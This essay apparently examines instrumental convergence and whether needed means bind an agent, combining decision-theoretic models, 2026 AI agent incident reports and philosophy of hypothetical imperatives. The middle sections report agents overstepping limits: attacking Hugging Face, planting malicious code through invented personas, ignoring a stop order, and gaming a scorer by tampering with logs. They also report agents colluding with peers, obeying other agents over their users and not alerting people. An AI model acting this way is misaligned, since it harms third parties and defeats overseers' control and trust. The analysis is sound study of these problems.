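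Thorstad also objects to the kind of agent in the model. It is supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but its mind is too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. It also has no moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. Thorstad accepts that a system could understand morality without being motivated by it, but he wants an argument that this will happen. He also suspects that some of the modelled threats have simple remedies. For example, designers could have an agent estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally acceptable, and ignore any action that scores too low.

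The objection about designers seems the most important for agents that carry out tasks, but it doesn't refute Omohundro, who says the drives are present only "unless explicitly counteracted". The question is then whether designers will counteract them. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also examines, shows what designers would have to get right. It divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and can extract resources there that would be more useful to it elsewhere, its best strategy is to extract them. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. He replies that designers could give the region where people live a large weight in the agent's goals, so the agent would want to move resources into it.

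The simulation example suggests that both sides are partly right. An agent that cares only about finishing by Friday doesn't care what another team could do with its own allocated hours, so in the model the agent would take them. The group's ban corrects this if it leads the agent to give the other team's claim some weight. But the group could write the ban only because it had thought of other teams' allocations in advance. Thorstad's remedy works region by region, and only for the regions that designers think of. The group may not have thought of, say, the storage space that a rerun would fill.

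### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants more than Thorstad. He accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent will have desires, and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks which choices this would make more likely. In his model, a desire function gives each way the world could go a number for how well it satisfies the agent. No world is more likely than another to get a high number, and the number for one world is independent of the number for another.

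So in any one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts to the other. If all we know is that it must choose between acquiring resources and leaving them alone, both choices are equally likely. But Gallow finds three biases when the agent has three or more options or faces a series of decisions.

The agent will tend to favour acts that leave less to chance. An act that leads to one world for certain is as good or bad as that world. An act with many possible results has the average value of those results, weighted by their probabilities, which tends to be less extreme. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several. If the utilities of worlds follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. The relative spread is 1 for a certain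 result, about 0.71 for an even chance of two and 0.5 for an even chance of four. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance, and suspects that becoming more intelligent leaves more, since the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

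In many decisions, an agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, and it works much like the hub. An agent that can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's will probably wait, because stopping is worthwhile only if today's prize is better than all the later ones.

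An option that leads to more choices doesn't always bring more safety or resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, so here the bias works against self-preservation.

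Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), argues from convergence towards the conclusion that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. Gallow thinks that his three biases support this weakly at best. They make some acts more likely than others, but not necessarily likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. It is also unclear whether the biases make catastrophe more or less likely. Getting rid of humans might leave an agent with fewer choices, because other agents constantly force new decisions on it.

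A defender of convergence can reply that these models leave out acts that improve the agent's later position. Getting 60 more hours is seldom an end result. It makes whatever the agent tries next more likely to work. The finding of even odds comes from treating acquisition as a one-off act, and Gallow's examples of repeated decisions vary the number of later choices but not how well the agent can carry them out.

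Gallow's treatment of outcomes adds to the problem. His preferred version of the model counts "simulations finished with extra hours" and "simulations finished without them" as different worlds, and gives them unrelated values. An agent that wants the results and doesn't mind how it gets them would almost never turn up in such a draw. Gallow's reason is that a real agent might care how it reaches an outcome, as one that loves calculating pi might resent any interruption. But the research group asked for results by Friday, and tasks given to AI agents are often like that. For an agent with such a task, more computing time is useful because it provides another way to get the same result.

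### Power as a range of possible results

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, directly represents an agent's later positions as points in a branching tree of choices and chance events. He measures the agent's power at any point by the range of probabilities it can give to the final outcomes. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has random final goals, but he allows several branches to end in the same outcome.

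Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Without extra computing time, the agent can give any one outcome a 50 per cent chance, leaving 25 per cent for each of the other two. With extra time, it can raise that chance to 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. The extra time gives it a wider range of options, whichever outcome it favours. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals will almost certainly choose the wider range in such a case, since any agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better with it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power can work in this way, though he admits that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to suppose that a resource helps with every possible end.

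Gallow warns that results like this can be trivial. If "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney answers that his measure doesn't depend on what a particular agent wants, and that his result also implies a willingness to take risks. If the agent in the example cares about only one of the outcomes, it would accept up to a 37.5 per cent risk of ending up with nothing to get the extra time. This prediction is substantive, and it matters to anyone who hopes to deter such an agent.

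The prediction weakens when each option offers something the other lacks, as is true of most real choices. Suppose one path lets the agent rule out any one of three outcomes and leaves the other two equally likely. A second path lets it give any one outcome a 60 per cent chance and leaves the others at 20 per cent each. The first path is better for an agent that dislikes only one outcome, because it can rule that outcome out, but the second is better for an agent that wants only one outcome, because it offers a 60 per cent chance of getting it instead of 50. Which path gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose when we know nothing about their goals.

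The trade-offs matter less for an agent with nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have nothing to gain from a different position, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out things the agent might want, such as a quiet life. The simulation agent is clearly in the second kind of world. But if it can use 60 unused hours without giving anything up, it gains options and loses almost none, so the prediction is fairly strong again.

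Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such. One agent can also gain power without reducing anyone else's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza together are so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's gain can come at another's expense. If the other team needs its hours back on Thursday, the simulation agent's wider range of options leaves that team with fewer.

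### A claim about what agents will do

Words such as "reason", "rational" and "value" in these arguments can make convergence sound like advice. Bostrom speaks of intelligence because he wants to predict what different systems would do, and he sets aside whether their behaviour would be rational in a fuller sense or morally justifiable. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his prediction requires only skill at working out means to ends, and the man could still excel at that.

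In von Wright's terms, the convergence thesis describes a regularity, not a norm. If researchers found that AI agents mostly leave spare computing time alone, they would revise the thesis.

The assumption that agents maximise expected utility complicates this a little, because many people also treat it as a standard that rational agents should meet. By that standard, an agent that passes up 60 free hours it needs has made a mistake. But the theorems use the assumption only to describe how agents choose, and they make no predictions about agents that choose differently. They show that 18 out of 24 arrangements of rewards lead an agent to the hub, but we can't tell from that count whether an agent whose rewards favour the hub does something wrong by going left.

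## What AI agents have done when a rule stood in the way

Suppose that on Friday an administrator finds one of the simulation agent's jobs on another team's account. The agent may have noticed the ban and decided to use the hours anyway, it may have lost track of the ban during a week's work, or the group may have forgotten to put the ban in the agent's instructions. To tell which happened, the administrator would have to know whether the agent came up with the subgoal itself, whether anyone had told it not to use another team's account, and whether its records show that it considered the rule and acted against it.

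In 2026, AI companies and testers disclosed a series of incidents in which an agent did something that the people in charge of it didn't want. Only some of the agents had a stated rule against what they did, and most of the evidence that an agent noticed the rule and went ahead anyway comes from one incident.

### Agents without a stated rule

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

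The agent derived these subgoals itself. AISI had asked it to solve the challenge and had never told it to deceive anyone. The deception was meant to get the code approved, as a step toward solving the challenge.

AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had not been clear to the testers that models with safety training needed such an instruction. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, so a rule did exist, though AISI had not included it in the agents' instructions. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This shows that the agent noticed an objection and treated it as an obstacle, but not that it knew it was dealing with real people. AISI can't yet say whether or when it knew.

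Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also affected one another, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules, but some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

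The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name fits cases where the agent pursues what people asked for by means they hadn't thought to exclude. Thorstad's remedy for resource-seeking had the same problem.

People can also remove a rule without noticing. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb didn't want this and expected Muse to ask him first, but he had set its permission to "Always", so under its settings it already had his approval.

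### Rules that an agent may have lost

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) explains that the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory.

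In this case the agent had been given a rule and had once followed it. If it really was no longer taking the rule into account, it wasn't knowingly breaking it, and in von Wright's terms this would be closer to a failure than to disobedience. The subgoal was also hardly self-derived, since the task was already leading to deleting mail and the agent only skipped the approval.

The explanation works less well for what happened next, when Yue told the agent to stop and it carried on, as Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* also reports. A fresh order can't have been lost in the same way. Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Her question had just reminded it of the rule, so we can infer little from its answer about what it was taking into account while it deleted her mail.

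*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports 4,416 trials with models from seven companies. The results suggest that agents become less likely to obey prohibitions in long conversations, but continue to obey instructions to do something. The agents worked in a simulated environment where commands had no real effect, and the researchers scored them by searching their output for set patterns of text.

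If the finding carries over to real work, the simulation agent could, after a few days, still be following the command to finish by Friday but no longer following the ban on using other teams' hours. It would seem to an observer to be putting its goal above the rule, although it had never compared the two.

For this reason, counts of how often agents overstep are hard to interpret. SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of cases, across thousands of test runs. We can't tell from that percentage alone how many of the agents had forgotten a limit, misread it or knowingly crossed it. Mint reports that by May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had collected as many as 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their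 users' intent, but an agent can do that without breaking a stated rule, because users intend many things they never state as rules.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, to prove it had done so. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

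OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day in August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

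The agents reached Hugging Face through a chain of subgoals. They had to produce a flag, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they had been instructed to use one particular software weakness and warned that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. They therefore wanted to appear to have obeyed, so they needed to know how the automatic scorer judged them. They hoped to find out from material stored at Hugging Face.

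Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The system labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in a solution to their task or in records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or passwords. For about 60 per cent, the main motive was to understand the scorer. The investigators, who had no time to check the classifications in detail, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers.

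The whole chain rested on a mistake about how the agents were scored. Some agents had read a published description of ExploitGym in which the scorer checks how an agent obtained its flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so an agent could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag it already had. In von Wright's schema for practical reasoning, the agents were wrong about what their goal required, and a false belief of this kind can lead to a subgoal as easily as a true one.

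The threat of failure affected these agents' behaviour but didn't make them keep to the permitted method. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in tampering with the log of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

### Whose subgoal it was

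No person at OpenAI told an agent to attack Hugging Face, but not every agent necessarily came up with the idea itself. Of the 100 agents, 25 joined at least partly because another agent assigned them the work or because they were dividing it up. OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. An agent that joined this way was following an instruction from a source that had no authority to give it.

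Training may also have made the attack more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. The agents' written reasoning shows planning, but their readiness to plan such actions could be a habit learned in training.

Some agents worked against the goal that OpenAI had set them. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left for its task agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. If a subgoal is something an agent would drop once the goal it serves is taken away, these agents were no longer pursuing a subgoal of "pass this task". Either they had acquired another goal or they were repeating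 a habit of cooperation. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in certain cases, and one of its researchers suggested that this training could explain the behavior. Several volunteers had also concluded that they would fail their own tasks anyway, so they were giving up less than it seems.

### Agents that noticed the limit and went on

The evidence that agents knew they were overstepping is stronger here than in Yue's case because it comes from what they wrote at the time. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 records for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they were, and the researchers saw no case in which an agent decided that the attack was part of its task. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued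 because "task impossible, peers doing it."

This agent identified a limit, considered it and acted against it for a stated reason. But even here, the limit on attacking Hugging Face came from what the agent had permission to do. The explicit prohibition covered how to obtain the flag, and the agents discussed it at length while they looked for ways around it.

Other agents did hold back. A few wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to take part. Another continued the attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. One agent involved in the break-in found that it could send email from somebody else's account, and considered using it to politely ask a dataset's owner for access. It proposed this to the other agents, but dropped the idea after one of them vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

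In a different exchange, an agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. These agents changed their behaviour when they received a prohibition or a permission, even from a source with no right to issue either, and a message from another agent affected them more than a limit set by their user.

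Few agents showed such restraint. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it, some perhaps only briefly. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered telling a person what other agents were doing, but none did.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The records were so long that AI agents had to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. These limits make the percentages uncertain, but they matter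 less to the claim that some agents knew they were out of scope, since a few clear quotations are enough to support it.

### The case for ordinary engineering failure

In July, before either report came out, Fortune (2026) described the agents as simply completing a task, unaware that they were hacking. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. The agents' written reasoning has since undermined the claim that they were unaware. Carreira's remark can still be true, because an agent can enter a system it knows is off limits without wanting to damage it.

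A better version of this reading blames how OpenAI ran its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals OpenAI missed. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp what this meant. OpenAI had also left its monitoring of agents' written reasoning off for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

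ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for another way to complete it, so OpenAI could have removed much of the motive for doing so by removing the broken tasks.

These failures explain why the agents had a motive and an opportunity, but not why an agent continued after writing that the attack was out of scope. The engineering explanation is compatible with saying that the agent overrode a rule, and it is probably more useful to somebody who wants to prevent a repeat soon.

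The engineering account may explain some other incidents almost entirely. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* contrasts OpenAI's agents, which got around restrictions, with those of Google, Meta and Anthropic, which reached real systems because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the error, and the model then broke into another company's systems and changed them. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of the test hasn't knowingly broken a rule about real companies.

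Some later disclosures involve tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Mint reports that in September OpenAI revealed that a model had trouble finding public statistics and entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. The model derived that step itself, and OpenAI said the model had no permission to take it. However, a lack of permission is weaker evidence of a stated rule than an explicit ban.

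Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October includes a violation of an explicit prohibition. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted a federal form after being told not to, used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, and sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The form incident resembles the simulation example because an agent did something it had been specifically told not to do. But, as with the job on the wrong account, the submitted form doesn't show whether the agent weighed the prohibition, misunderstood it or no longer had it when it submitted the form.

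### Experiments that vary the instructions

Disclosed incidents rarely show how the same agent would handle the same task under a different rule. Researchers can test this, but only in artificial scenarios.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes the means an agent chooses from the results it is ordered to reach. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent is under pressure to meet a performance target and could do so by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has two versions, one with instructions that order the agent to reach the outcome and one with instructions that only state an ideal figure. Everything else stays the same, so a violation in the second version is more clearly the agent's own initiative. The researchers tested 12 models and had four other models judge the results. The judges agreed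 well, scoring 0.81 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer to the simulation agent, because it tests whether agents acquire resources or resist shutdown when nobody has told them to. The agents work in realistic file systems that contain policies, logs and tools, and little in the task nudges them towards misbehaviour. Each model completes 168 runs. The researchers vary eight conditions, including how clear the instructions are, what the agent is permitted to do, and whether the honest way of finishing the task is blocked. The last condition allows a direct test of what AISI and OpenAI inferred from their incidents, that an agent is more likely to overstep when it can't succeed legitimately.

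*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of a short rule in the prompt on its own by adding one of two endings to the same request. One tells the model to prioritise finishing the task without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needs. The other requires openness and forbids such things as deception, resisting shutdown and using credentials. Another model judges whether each answer proposes or endorses the kind of behaviour that the second ending forbids. The measure is the difference between the percentages of such answers under the two endings.

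A large gap would show that a written rule changes what a model proposes, but not that it changes what an agent does. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which also scores models' written answers, similarly warns that an answer containing such reasoning doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal or that it would behave the same way in another context. Researchers would have to look inside the model to establish that it has such a goal.

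After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its own comparison of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Giving the model the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the instructions.

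## Whether needing a means creates an obligation to take it

The simulation agent's practical syllogism ended with "so it must get 60 more hours". Most philosophers agree that the agent has gone wrong if it keeps its goal and its belief but never fills in the form that would get it the hours. They disagree about what it has violated, and some doubt that it has violated anything it had a reason to respect.

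### Kant's hypothetical imperative

Immanuel Kant gave the question its modern form in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A categorical imperative, such as the command not to make lying promises, applies to people regardless of what they want. A hypothetical imperative tells them what to do if they will a certain end. All hypothetical imperatives rest on the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within their power, insofar as reason governs their actions.

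Kant thought this principle analytic, meaning it is true because of what "willing an end" involves. Someone can wish to speak Greek and do nothing about it, but someone who wills it has already begun to learn, which includes using the means. By this account, an agent that wills the finished simulations needs no further command to get the hours. The phrase "in so far as reason governs" allows for failure. People are imperfectly rational and can shrink from the means to an end they will, so they experience the principle as an "ought". Kant held that a perfectly rational being would simply take the means and no imperative would apply to it.

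An agent's attitudes can fit together without giving it a reason to act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains. Suppose a typing error leads the agent to believe the simulations need 160 hours when they need only 90. Seeking 60 more hours would be coherent, because it fits the agent's goal and belief, but the agent has no reason to seek them, since it would finish without them. The question of whether the subgoal is binding could therefore be about the agent's coherence or its reasons.

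This kind of incoherence is also rarer than it looks. An agent is incoherent only if it intends an end, believes it will reach that end only if it now intends the means, and still doesn't intend the means. A student who intends to earn a doctorate doesn't have to intend today to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to intend it later. Likewise, the agent can leave its form until Wednesday if approval takes a day. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt doesn't have to intend the pain, because she can pull the tooth without intending it. Similarly, if the cluster topped up allocations automatically, the agent would need the hours but wouldn't have to intend to get them.

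### What the "ought" applies to

Let E stand for "the agent intends to finish by Friday", B for "the agent believes it will finish only if it intends to get 60 more hours", and M for "the agent intends to get 60 more hours". O means "it ought to be that", and the arrow means "if … then". Kant's principle then has two readings:

- Narrow scope: (E and B) → O(M)
- Wide scope: O((E and B) → M)

On the narrow reading, the "ought" applies only to the means. If E and B are true on Monday, O(M) follows, so the agent ought to intend to get the hours. On the wide reading, the "ought" applies to the whole conditional. The agent can satisfy it by intending to get the hours, giving up the deadline, or ceasing to believe that it needs the hours. E and B alone therefore don't determine whether it ought to intend to get the hours.

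The narrow reading is open to the bootstrapping objection. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes she can do so only if she intends to kill her rival. On the narrow reading, that intention and belief are enough to make it true that she ought to intend to kill him. Way makes the general point in *Instrumental Rationality* that having an end doesn't make it right to use a wicked or crazy means, even when the end calls for it.

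The simulation agent could be in a similar position. Suppose the administrators have refused its application, the group won't pay a provider, and nobody will move the deadline. The agent now believes it can finish only by charging another team. On the narrow reading, it ought to intend to do so. The same reading would have supported the attack on Hugging Face for any agent that believed it could pass its test only by breaking in, even though that belief was false.

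John Broome is a leading defender of the wide reading, which avoids this result. The ruler can meet the requirement by giving up power, and the simulation agent can meet it by accepting that it will miss the deadline and telling the group. On this reading, the subgoal of 60 hours is one way to meet a conditional requirement, and the agent isn't required to prefer it to the others.

A defender of the narrow reading can reply that "rationality requires it" doesn't imply "you ought to do it". The ruler would be incoherent if she kept her ambition and refused to intend the murder, but that would not give her a reason to commit it. This reply answers the objection but makes the requirement much weaker, because rationality could then require the agent to intend to get the 60 hours even when it had no reason to get them.

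The wide reading has problems too, because an agent could satisfy it by persuading itself, against the evidence, that 100 hours are enough. We would need a separate norm about belief to explain why that is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises a harder case, in which the ruler can't change either her intention or her belief. Her only way to meet the wide requirement is then to intend the murder. If she ought to do whatever is necessary to meet a requirement, she ought to intend the murder after all. People can usually change their minds, but an AI agent trained never to abandon a task might be much closer to the ruler's position, and for such an agent the two readings would have nearly the same consequences. Developers who want the wide reading to make a practical difference would have to ensure that the agent can stop and report failure.

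A conditional requirement can also become unconditional if the agent ought to have the goal. In standard logics of obligation, O(M) follows from the wide requirement together with O(E) and O(B). So if the group's order means that the agent ought to intend to finish by Friday, and the evidence means that it ought to believe it needs the hours, then it ought to intend to get them, and this obligation would come partly from the order.

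But a bad enough means can also count against the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a college that can improve its policy only if somebody kills an old don who vetoes every change. It doesn't follow that anyone ought to kill him, because the need to kill him is a strong reason against improving the policy. Similarly, if the agent's only remaining way to meet the deadline is to break the ban, we can doubt that it ought, all things considered, to meet it.

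### A principle that an agent can break

Why an agent should care about the "ought" is a separate question from where the "ought" belongs. According to Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, philosophers who follow David Hume aim to explain "ought" as a product of states such as desires and aversions. Reason only works out which means would serve those states. On this view, "the agent ought to get 60 more hours" describes how the agent's desire to finish relates to the facts about the cluster.

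Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that on this view the principle of taking the means to one's ends couldn't guide anyone. Suppose an agent's end is whatever it most wants, and it always does what it most wants. If it leaves the form blank, it must have wanted something else more, so finishing was not its end. Every apparent failure to take the means would then count as a change of end, and nobody could violate the principle. Korsgaard holds that a principle we can't violate can't guide us, because being guided by it means following it when we could have done otherwise.

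Her argument applies to a simple planning program that scores every available step and always takes the best one. An observer who inferred the program's goal from its choices would never see it neglect a means to that goal. "It gets more hours when it needs them" would describe a regularity in its behaviour, like the way the chess program protects its pawns. Agents built on language models, however, do leave out steps that their own plans call for, so they can fail in an ordinary sense. Whether such a lapse is a violation or merely a breakdown depends on what kind of agent an AI can be.

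Korsgaard also rejects the rationalist view that the principle is simply a truth that reason discovers. An agent that had learned this truth would still have to apply it to its own conduct, and the truth alone can't explain why the agent should do so.

Korsgaard's own view is that willing an end must involve more than being set on it at the moment. Otherwise, an agent that shrank from the means could drop the end, and nothing would require it to take the means. To will an end, an agent must therefore see itself as having a reason to pursue it. She concludes that the instrumental principle can't stand alone. Unless there are also norms that direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to any end.

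On this account, the subgoal of 60 hours can bind the agent only if some other norm gives it a reason to finish the simulations. The group's order might provide that reason if the agent has a reason to follow the group's orders. A superintelligent machine with an arbitrary final goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might have no such norm, and then it would not be required to acquire computing power, however useful that power was. Bostrom could accept this, because he predicts only that such a machine would try to acquire it.

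One objection to Korsgaard concerns people who pursue ends they disapprove of. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, takes her to hold that choosing an end involves endorsing it. But a smoker who thinks he should quit can still be clever or careless about finding a shop open at midnight, and if he is careless, he seems to make a mistake about means.

Wallace explains the mistake as a conflict between beliefs. To intend something, you have to believe that you can do it. If you also believe that you can do it only if you intend the means, and you know that you don't intend the means, your beliefs conflict. Suppose the simulation agent writes in its plan that it will finish by Friday and that this is impossible without 60 more hours, but includes no step for getting them. If the plan reflects what the agent believes, the agent has contradicted itself, even if the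 simulations are worthless. It can remove the contradiction by writing instead that it will be late. On Wallace's account, consistency in belief therefore puts the agent under a conditional requirement much like Broome's.

*The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects instead that Korsgaard misreads Kant. She traces both hypothetical and categorical imperatives to rational agents' capacity to give laws to themselves. The paper argues that this confuses norms of instrumental reasoning with moral norms, which Kant kept apart. Even if the objection is right about Kant, her main argument may survive, since she could argue without his authority that instrumental norms depend on norms for ends.

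### Reasons that don't depend on having the goal

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, starts from two thoughts that seem to conflict. Merely adopting the goal of killing someone doesn't give a would-be murderer a reason to poison them. Yet a would-be murderer who bungles the means to his goal is irrational in the same way as someone who bungles a worthy project.

Raz accepts both thoughts by denying that having a goal gives an agent a reason to take the means to it. He holds that the reason comes from the value of what the means would help bring about, whether or not the agent has made that a goal. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career and has no interest in feeding her two-year-old child, but she still has a reason to feed him, and so a reason to buy food.

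Under Raz's "facilitative principle," when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans open to us that would make it possible. If having the results by Friday is worthwhile, a reason to get the 60 hours existed before the agent formed any goal. If the results are worthless, the agent doesn't create a reason by aiming at them. On this view, the subgoal isn't a norm, though it may lead the agent to do what it already has reason to do.

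The principle also makes reasons for means depend on circumstances. Raz says that during an airline strike he still has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island, but no reason to buy a plane ticket there. Likewise, the agent has no reason to fill in the form if the administrators have stopped taking applications. Reasons for plans also differ in strength because the plans have different drawbacks. The value of the results might give the agent some reason to charge the other team, but the ban and the other team's claim could easily outweigh that reason.

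Even saying that there is "some reason" to take a means may sound too strong. Killing yourself would relieve pangs of hunger, but it is odd to say that a hungry person therefore has a reason to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz and others reply that we seldom mention a reason when other reasons vastly outweigh it, so mentioning it sounds odd even if it exists. If this reply works, we can admit that the forbidden hours would be useful without suggesting that there is a serious case for taking them.

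*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) raises a problem for views that ignore the agent's intentions. Suppose the group would be equally happy with one detailed simulation or several rough ones, and only the detailed one needs the 60 hours. If the agent has decided on the rough ones, getting the hours would be pointless, even though the detailed simulation is still worth doing. So the agent's choice of end seems to affect which means it has reason to take.

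Raz has a partial answer, because he grants that an intention can change an agent's circumstances. If two films are equally worth seeing and someone buys a ticket for one, they have a better reason to see that one. Similarly, an agent that has already spent 40 hours on the detailed simulation has a better reason to continue with it. Raz adds in a footnote that if someone is certain not to do a worthwhile thing, there is no reason to take steps that would make it possible. The agent's intention would then matter because it helps us predict what the agent will do.

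Prediction matters in another example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he has to accept the invitation to do so. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he shouldn't accept. Some philosophers answer that he ought to accept and write the review, and that his laziness is no excuse. An administrator has a similar problem with an agent that tends to lose track of long tasks. The agent needs the 60 hours to finish, but if it is likely to waste them, giving them to somebody else may be better.

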